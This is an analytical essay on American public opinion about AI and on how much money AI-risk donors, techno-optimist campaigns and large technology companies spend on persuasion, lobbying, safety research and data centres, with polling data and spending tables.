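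- A Politico poll found 37% in favour of a new data centre in their area and 28% against. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their electricity bill, and to 12% at $50. These figures are from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

The gap between the parties also depends on the poll. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, a five-point gap. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the gap was 22 points, with Democrats at 76% and Republicans at 54%. President Trump had spoken out against a slowdown by then, which may have influenced some Republicans, but the two pollsters also use different samples and questions. Advocates on either side can easily find a number that suits them, so the most informative comparisons are between answers to the same question over time.

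### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The AI ethics group has long argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. In June 2023 the journal Nature made the same complaint in an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, relies on a basic principle of risk management, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the discussion comes at the expense of other problems.

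*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It adds that more investment would not necessarily mean less work on bias or surveillance. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

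Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had the 4,800 Americans mentioned above. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms, or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause.

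The table gives the difference that the catastrophe headlines made compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

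Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look statistically significant by chance, so they adjusted the results for the number of tests. An asterisk marks results that still pass the usual 5% threshold after this adjustment.

The headlines made people take catastrophe somewhat more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. The exception was Study 2, where it fell by 0.42, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). That fall is some evidence of distraction, but it was probably a fluke, because Study 3 was larger, had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, and found a small change in the opposite direction.

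These experiments are much better evidence than the assertions on both sides, but they measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the researchers balanced them only for gender and ideology. More importantly, a survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a parliament or a newspaper has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

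There is some evidence about institutions, mostly from 2023. A person who works in AI governance, and is closer to the AI-risk camp than to its critics, analysed what happened after that spring's warnings about AI risk and found that Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. Searches about copyright were somewhat lower when interest in AI extinction risk was high, but the analysis could not rule out other causes.

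The evidence from policy was mixed. President Biden's order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes could handle those issues better. That division of labour was reasonable, but it meant heads of government spent most of their time on the dangers that AI-risk advocates care about.

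Grants to AI ethics groups continued in 2023. In August the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. That is well over twice the $77 million in AI-risk grants that outsiders counted for 2023, but the foundations gave no timetable for their pledge.

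AI-risk funding has since grown enormously, and Loi and colleagues argue that the field receives outsized resources. When existential risk takes up much of the money for alignment research, they say, even present dangers such as chatbots manipulating people's emotions can be neglected. The objection would be stronger if the same donors were choosing between the two. Moskovitz and Tallinn funded AI safety because they were worried about catastrophe, and without that worry much of the money would probably have gone to global health or stayed invested. Competition for politicians' time is a more plausible problem, because work on superintelligence leaves a senator less time for issues such as hiring software.

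### The claim that donors manufactured distrust

In November 2025, David Sacks went further than the critics who complain of distraction, arguing on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied partly on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with extinction. Roytburg reports that her map has hundreds of entries, from university laboratories to blogs, and that she traces much of their money to a few donors close to effective altruism. Weiss-Blatt considers the movement "top down" and thinks it only looks grassroots.

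Open Philanthropy replied that it believes technology has greatly improved people's lives, funds a good deal of scientific progress, and supports nonpartisan work on risks that politicians of both parties recognise. This responded to the charge of gloom but did not address whether its grants had changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, addressed that question more directly when he told Roytburg that groups can share language without coordinating, and that most people's fears about AI are "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

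Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors pay for most of the field, and the letters, journalism fellowships and sponsored videos described earlier show how their money could reach the public. They don't show whether it changed many minds, but several kinds of evidence bear on that.

The jump from 38% to 52% came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and early August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In those months ChatGPT spread around the world, GPT-4 came out, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and two donor-funded nonprofits published the pause letter and the extinction statement. A yearly poll can't separate the effects of these events, so the advocates may have caused some of the rise with two open letters that cost very little.

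The spending came later. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) roughly doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign and most of the sponsored videos date from 2025 or 2026. If spending drove concern, concern should have risen with it, but Pew's measure went from 51% in 2024 to 50% and then 52%, changes small enough to be due to chance. However, Pew asks about AI in daily life, so the campaigns could have made more people afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

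People who worry about AI mostly give reasons that have little to do with extinction. Job losses were already among the leading reasons for concern in 2021. By June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that about seven in ten expected job cuts. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. When Politico asked voters about their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses.

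This is strong evidence against the idea that warnings of a "Godlike" AI turned the public against the technology. It is weaker evidence against a broader version of Sacks's claim, because AI-risk groups now advertise about jobs and children too. But most of the public was already worried before those advertisements ran. AI executives have also predicted large job losses, and they reach far more people than any nonprofit does.

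The age pattern fits the economic explanation best. Among people under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while general concern about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Sponsored YouTube videos may have contributed, since they reach many young people, but they would not explain why concern fell among people in their fifties.

Sacks cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China saw more benefits than harms in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to the effect of "propaganda money" on the American debate. But the survey found similar shares in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where AI-risk donors have spent much less. Its Chinese sample was also more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people in China hear little public criticism of AI, which their government promotes.

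In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement over AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the other countries than in the United States, which gives Sacks some support. However, about half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were also mainly concerned, and Californian philanthropists seem unlikely to have caused the concern in Greece. In South Korea, a rich democracy with a large technology industry, the share was only 16%, so national attitudes evidently vary for many reasons besides advocacy.

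In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines about catastrophe were enough to raise people's estimate of the danger. If the effect lasted and millions of people saw such messages repeatedly, it could become substantial. But the headlines had less effect on concern about present harms, which makes up most of the public's distrust. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on a real campaign, for example by showing the "Protect What's Human" advertisements in randomly chosen cities and comparing opinion there with opinion elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute could have done this for a small fraction of $8 million, and the result would have been useful to its donors and critics.

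The evidence makes it unlikely that donors caused most of the distrust. They probably helped make extinction a respectable subject in 2023, which may have slightly increased general unease. Sacks's theory also doesn't easily explain why the public's worries differ so much from those of the donors who supposedly paid for them.

### The same test for the industry's campaigns

Pro-AI campaigns look even less effective by these standards. The share of Americans who are more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Build American AI announced its $10 million campaign in November 2025, between Pew's surveys of June 2025 and June 2026. Over that year, excitement fell by one point and concern rose by two. Among people under 30, whom TikTok lifestyle influencers might be expected to reach, excitement fell from 14% to 11%.

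Opinion might have worsened further without the campaign, and ten million dollars is little money for persuading more than 250 million adults. The group may also have spent much less than it promised. Its influencers may have made some people wary of Chinese AI, which Pew's question would not detect. A randomised test would have helped measure the effects of both this campaign and the Future of Life Institute's advertisements, but neither organisation has published one.

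Products had a better chance of winning people over, but more American adults still expect AI to be bad for society than good. In February 2026, 49% used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI to be bad for them and 23% expecting it to be good. People may find chatbots useful at work and still worry about how their employers will use them.

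Comparisons between countries also provide little evidence that pro-AI advocacy is effective. Andreessen's manifesto, the *All-In* podcast and Leading the Future are all American, yet the United States is among the most worried countries in Pew's survey. The comparison doesn't show that these efforts caused the worry either. American companies build most of the best-known AI systems, and Americans may hear more about AI of every kind.

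The industry's money has influenced officials more than voters. While excitement about AI was falling, investors helped shape President Trump's order against state AI laws and talked him out of another order on overseeing new models. By September 2026, only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI. Politicians who side with the industry therefore oppose the views of most of their voters.

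## Comparing the two sides' money on the same basis

AI-risk groups receive far more charitable money than techno-optimist groups. The companies building AI spend hundreds of times more than both combined, though hardly any of that pays for arguments about AI. AI-risk groups may spend slightly more on persuasion than the other side, but that depends on how much of the large technology companies' lobbying is about AI.

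### Persuasion in 2025 and 2026

The table adds up money for campaigns, lobbying and elections over the two years, in millions of dollars. The low columns include only the amounts that public records and cautious assumptions support. The high columns also include announced plans and gifts that may not all have led to spending.

| Spending | AI-risk, low | AI-risk, high | Techno-optimist, low | Techno-optimist, high |
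|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election groups, mainly in races for Congress | 23 | 48 | 38 | 61 |
| Meta's state election groups | – | – | 2 | 65 |
| Public campaigns | 8 | 48 | 1 | 10 |
| Campaigning and lobbying paid for by grants | 57 | 149 | not known | not known |
| Lobbying by AI companies and Andreessen Horowitz | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Sum | 88 | 252 | 50 | 152 |

The AI-risk side's low election figure is what the Public First network spent. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives the high figure, which includes individual donors, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and the populist Guardrails Alliance. Nobody has made a comparable count of AI executives' direct gifts to candidates, so the high columns probably make the AI-risk side look stronger than it was. Leading the Future spent $38 million on races. The $61 million figure is the total its super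 PACs reported raising, minus the roughly $20 million they had left.

For public campaigns, the low figure for the AI-risk side is the Future of Life Institute's $8 million of advertising. The high figure also includes Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, which may not have spent it all. For Build American AI, the low figure is its known spending on sign-up advertisements, and the high figure is the $10 million it announced.

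The largest AI-risk item, grant money spent on campaigning and lobbying, is also the least certain. Staff numbers and known budgets suggest that this work takes 5–10% of AI-risk grants. The low estimate takes 5% of 2025's $566 million and uses that amount for both 2025 and 2026. The high estimate uses 10% and counts only half of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, because many of that year's awards cover two or three years. Techno-optimist think tanks publish no comparable figures, so the techno-optimist totals are too low by an unknown amount.

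The lobbying figures for 2026 are incomplete. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of the year and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was outspending Nvidia. Anthropic appears only in the high AI-risk column because it also lobbies for ordinary business reasons.

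The midpoints are $170 million for the AI-risk side and $101 million for the techno-optimists. But the table leaves out most lobbying by the large technology companies, which came to $109 million in 2025. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the total for 2025 and 2026 would be $189 million. If a little over a third of that went toward keeping AI lightly regulated, the AI-risk side's lead would disappear. The filings don't show the actual share, which could be 10% or 60%.

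Undisclosed money could also change the result. Leading the Future announced about $59 million more than appears in federal filings. Curi reports that Greg Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, so some of that money may never have been given. That would leave $34 million undisclosed, which the network's nonprofit may hold. If Innovation Council Action also spent the $100 million it pledged, the techno-optimist maximum would rise to $286 million. Press reports of Public First Action's funds leave roughly $30 million unexplained, and counting it would raise the AI-risk maximum to $282 million.

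A broader definition of persuasion would raise the AI-risk side's total. If it included policy research, government placements and some field-building, up to 44% of that side's 2025 grants would count, or up to $249 million. But the same definition would also include the companies' policy staff, lawyers and podcasts, and nobody publishes what those cost.

Double counting is mainly a risk in the election figures, because money moves between a network's nonprofit and its super PACs. Some published totals also combine the two sides. Campaign Legal Center reports more than $180 million from "Big AI", in which it includes both Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz. That total is a reasonable measure of the industry's political spending, but using it as the techno-optimists' total would wrongly include their opponents' money.

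Each side's spending also partly depends on the other's. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want politicians to stay silent for fear of a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group.

### All nonprofit spending

Adding safety research, training and policy institutes gives the AI-risk side a clear lead.

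| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI-risk philanthropy | $566m–$933m | $1.3bn–$2.2bn |
| Techno-optimist nonprofits, generous guess | $200m | $200m |
| Ratio | 2.8–4.7 to 1 | 6.5–11 to 1 |

The techno-optimist figure assumes ten organisations with budgets of $20 million each, about the same as the budget of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a large advocacy group on the other side. That budget is probably too high, since the American Edge Project reported only $4 million on its first tax return. For the techno-optimist total to match even the low AI-risk estimate, hidden corporate donors would have had to give another $366 million in 2025, nearly ten times what Leading the Future spent on races for Congress.

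The low AI-risk figure for 2026 excludes the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic, whose totals depend on plans or rough estimates. One estimate for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million within a few months. The high figure adds $367 million, the largest likely gap in 2025, for donors missing from Manifund's list.

Some of the $1.85 billion total may be counted twice, because BlueDot Impact, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Lightcone Commons pass on money from other donors. Together they expected to give $108 million in 2026. Even if all of it was also counted under another funder's name, removing it would lower the total by only 6%.

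Deciding what belongs on the optimistic side is harder. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a survey by Campos and Schiff, distinguishes between charities that treat AI as a problem and those that use it as a tool, for example to read medical scans or track wildlife. Campos and Schiff think "AI for good" may be the most prominent form of AI philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation's plans for 2026 include about $750 million for purposes other than AI safety, some of it for using AI against disease. Counting such work would bring the two sides' funding much closer.

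Counting money spent on developing cancer drugs with AI as advocacy would be a mistake, though a successful drug might do more for AI's reputation than any campaign. Counting safety research as advocacy would be a mistake for the same reason. A grant to study how models deceive their users may produce alarming results, but it pays for the study whatever the results are.

### Everything, including investment

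Coefficient Giving expects to commit at least $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four companies planned to spend up to about $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day, so $1 billion would cover about half a day of their spending.

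The $740 billion figure overstates spending on AI because it uses the top of two companies' ranges and includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If only half of it were for AI, the total would be $370 billion, still at least 168 times the highest estimate of AI-risk philanthropy. Undisclosed political donations could not noticeably change this, since an extra $134 million would be less than 0.05% of even the smaller figure.

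Adding AI companies' funding rounds to cloud companies' capital spending could count a very large amount of money twice. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing, and AI companies spend much of what they raise on renting computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies use the rent to help pay for data centres, so the same chips may be counted twice. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, which has spent heavily on Microsoft's cloud services, so some of that investment may have returned to Microsoft.

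Coefficient's $1 billion pays mostly for research, security and training. The companies' $740 billion buys chips, buildings and electrical equipment, which they would need whatever the public thought about AI. Neither sum is advocacy spending. Data centres have also drawn opposition. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan.

Construction spending still matters politically. A company with a $200 billion construction programme has a strong reason to resist rules that would leave its data centres idle, and it can promise jobs and tax revenue to the places where it builds. It could also increase its lobbying tenfold without shareholders noticing the cost. This potential influence is a good reason to worry about the industry's power, but construction spending does not measure how much the industry has spent on persuasion so far. Some of it also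 pays for computers for Anthropic, which supports regulation.

### Weiss-Blatt's half a billion and $1 billion

The best-known total for the AI-risk side comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher whose work David Sacks cited. She wrote in Techdirt in 2023 that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014. She used public grant lists, mainly from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out work on fairness, privacy, jobs and other near-term concerns.

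That total is roughly right. Campos and Schiff give $330 million for Open Philanthropy's grants by 2023. Public grant lists suggest about $53 million from SFF, $32 million from the Future Fund and $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which brings the sum to $425 million. Other donors, and FTX grants that recipients later had to return, could explain much of the remaining $75 million. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, but removing the double counting would lower the sum by only a few million dollars.

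Weiss-Blatt accurately described the money as funding an "ecosystem". But her article goes from the total to describing an influence operation without estimating how much of the money paid for influence. If campaigning took the same 5–10% share as in 2025, it received $25 million to $50 million over about ten years. Even under the broadest definition of persuasion, the share would be 44%, or $220 million.

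She later raised the total. A post on X, copied in *Test Information Space*, a collection of saved links, added the Future of Life Institute's $665 million cryptocurrency gift to two existing tallies:

| Existing tally | With the $665m gift | Weiss-Blatt's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|
| $500m | $1.165bn | $1.1bn |
| $883m | $1.548bn | $1.5bn |

The arithmetic is correct, but the sum mixes grants that funders had made with a gift that one recipient had mostly kept. The size of the gift also conflicts with the Techdirt article's claim that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. That may have been true of one year's donations, but it can't be true overall if Vitalik Buterin's gift was worth anything close to $665 million.

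By November 2025, when Sacks used the $1 billion figure, AI-risk philanthropy had passed that amount even without the cryptocurrency. It came to half a billion dollars by 2023, $450 million to $750 million in 2024 and $566 million to $933 million in 2025, for a total of $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion. Sacks's number was therefore too low for AI-risk philanthropy as a whole, but he was wrong to call it "propaganda money". Roytburg reports that Weiss-Blatt herself described it as money for studying or reducing the risk.

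Neither of Weiss-Blatt's totals includes money from the other side. In 2023, that left out little organised techno-optimist advocacy, which was just beginning, but it did leave out the large technology companies, which had been lobbying for years. By late 2025, it also left out Leading the Future's money and Andreessen Horowitz's growing lobbying.

According to the Techdirt article, the psychologist Steven Pinker calculated that the half-billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives through malaria charities, at about $5,000 each. Donors do face a choice of this kind, though someone who thinks AI might kill billions of people would reject the comparison. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggests that spending on AI and similar causes was squeezing effective altruists' grants for global health, although its 2025 numbers were rough.

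In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a right-wing advocacy group, reported a much larger total, saying that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's presentation of these figures deceptive. Not all of the $5.9 billion can have gone to AI risk, because the highest estimates for each year through the end of 2026 total only about $4.4 billion. Coefficient also funds work on malaria, farm animals and economic growth. A narrower figure in the Bull Moose report, $611 million, combines gifts to candidates and political groups with gifts to AI safety organisations. Any spending total should exclude the $37.8 billion in pledges, just as it should exclude Innovation Council Action's $100 million.

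### Ratios of capability to safety spending

AI-risk advocates also have figures they like to cite. Tristan Harris, cofounder of the Center for Humane Technology, often says that for every dollar spent on making AI safe, $2,000 goes into making it more powerful, an estimate he credits to Stuart Russell. Such ratios can be reproduced, but only by making particular choices about what to count.

Tom's Hardware put the four large companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. Technical safety research received an estimated 35–45% of that year's $566 million in AI-risk grants, or $198 million to $255 million. The ratio of capital spending to these grants is therefore between 1,600 and 2,070 to 1. A figure of 2,000 to 1 is about right if it compares all capital spending with only the philanthropic funding for technical safety research.

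Adding the companies' own safety work lowers the ratio a lot. A rough estimate, based on guesses about team sizes and salaries, is that four AI companies spent $32 million on safety research in 2023. If that had grown tenfold by 2025, the ratio would fall to between 710 and 790 to 1. Counting only half of the capital spending, to exclude warehouses and other non-AI uses, would then halve the ratio. Any ratio between about 350 to 1 and 2,000 to 1 is therefore defensible for 2025.

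Some work also belongs on both sides of the ratio. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and more useful to customers. Safety researchers need powerful models and the chips to run them, so some of the money spent on building AI also helps them.

Despite these difficulties, the advocates are right that companies spend far more on building AI than anyone spends on controlling it, even at a ratio of 350 to 1. But construction costs much more than most research, so the ratio doesn't show how much safety research would be enough. A fairer comparison would use research budgets. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Companies don't publish the numbers needed to check how far they are from that share.

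The 2,000 to 1 ratio also doesn't measure spending on persuasion. An advocate who uses it to suggest that the industry drowns out warnings makes the same kind of error as Sacks, by treating money for building AI as money for talking about it.

### Foundations concerned with present harms

In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment to give people more say in how AI affects democracy, education, work and culture. Many critics of AI-risk philanthropy would prefer this kind of giving, but most published comparisons of the two sides' funding leave it out.

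At $100 million a year, Humanity AI would add about 5% to the $1.85 billion expected from AI-risk funders in 2026. The gap was much smaller in 2023. Ten foundations promised more than $200 million that November, which comes to about $40 million to $67 million a year if spread over three to five years, compared with $77 million from AI-risk funders. Ford, MacArthur and several others joined both pledges, so adding the 2023 pledge to Humanity AI's $500 million may count some grants twice.

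Whether to add this money to the AI-risk side depends on the question being asked. Campos and Schiff point out that the AI ethics and AI-risk communities both care about misinformation, privacy, job losses and independent audits of AI systems. If a state is considering a law on audits, it makes sense to count both as supporters of regulation. They should be counted separately when the question is who funds warnings about extinction, since many people in the AI ethics camp think those warnings do harm.

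Including the foundations would barely change the comparison of spending on persuasion. If a tenth of Humanity AI's money pays for campaigning, that is $10 million a year. Much of the rest is likely to support research, schools and the arts.

### 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2026

The two sides' positions have changed so much that a total for the whole period hides most of what happened.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
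|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk philanthropy | about $7m | about $40m | about $77m | $1.3bn–$2.2bn |
| AI-risk persuasion | no estimate | no estimate | $4m–$8m | $60m–$190m |
| Techno-optimist persuasion | no estimate | no estimate | about $1m | $40m–$140m |
| Joint pledges on present harms | none known | $27m, made in 2017 | over $200m | $100m a year |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $23bn | $69bn | $140bn | $740bn |

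The Future of Life Institute received $11.2 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy in 2015 and awarded about $7 million. Adding the two figures gives $18 million, but this counts the awarded money twice. Campos and Schiff also treat the $1 billion promised to OpenAI that year as a donation, though only about 13% of it had arrived by the end of 2021, and it paid for building AI as well as for safety research.

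Timing affects the 2019 figure even more. Open Philanthropy's commitment to Georgetown's CSET that year was larger than the $40 million estimate for the field, so the estimate must have spread the grant over several years or left it out. The main joint effort on present harms was a $27 million fund that Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and others had set up in 2017. If it lasted four years, it spent about $7 million a year.

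For 2023, AI-risk groups' spending on persuasion is estimated as 5–10% of AI-risk grants, a share taken from a later period, and compared with Andreessen Horowitz's spending on federal lobbying. On that narrow basis, AI-risk groups spent at least four times as much as the organised techno-optimists. The large technology companies were already spending far more on lobbying than either group, though AI was one of many subjects they lobbied on. By 2026, investors and executives had built a political operation roughly the same size as their opponents'.

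The four companies' capital spending grew about 32-fold between 2015 and 2026, while AI-risk philanthropy grew about 190- to 310-fold. The capital spending figures for the first three years come from the companies' annual reports. The companies spent about 3,300 times as much as AI-risk donors in 2015, 1,700 to 1,800 times as much in 2019 and 2023, and 340 to 570 times as much in 2026. But much of the earlier spending went to Amazon's warehouses and Google's search engine. If AI was only 5% of the 2015 total, the companies spent about 160 times as much on AI that year as AI-risk donors gave, and the gap has since widened.
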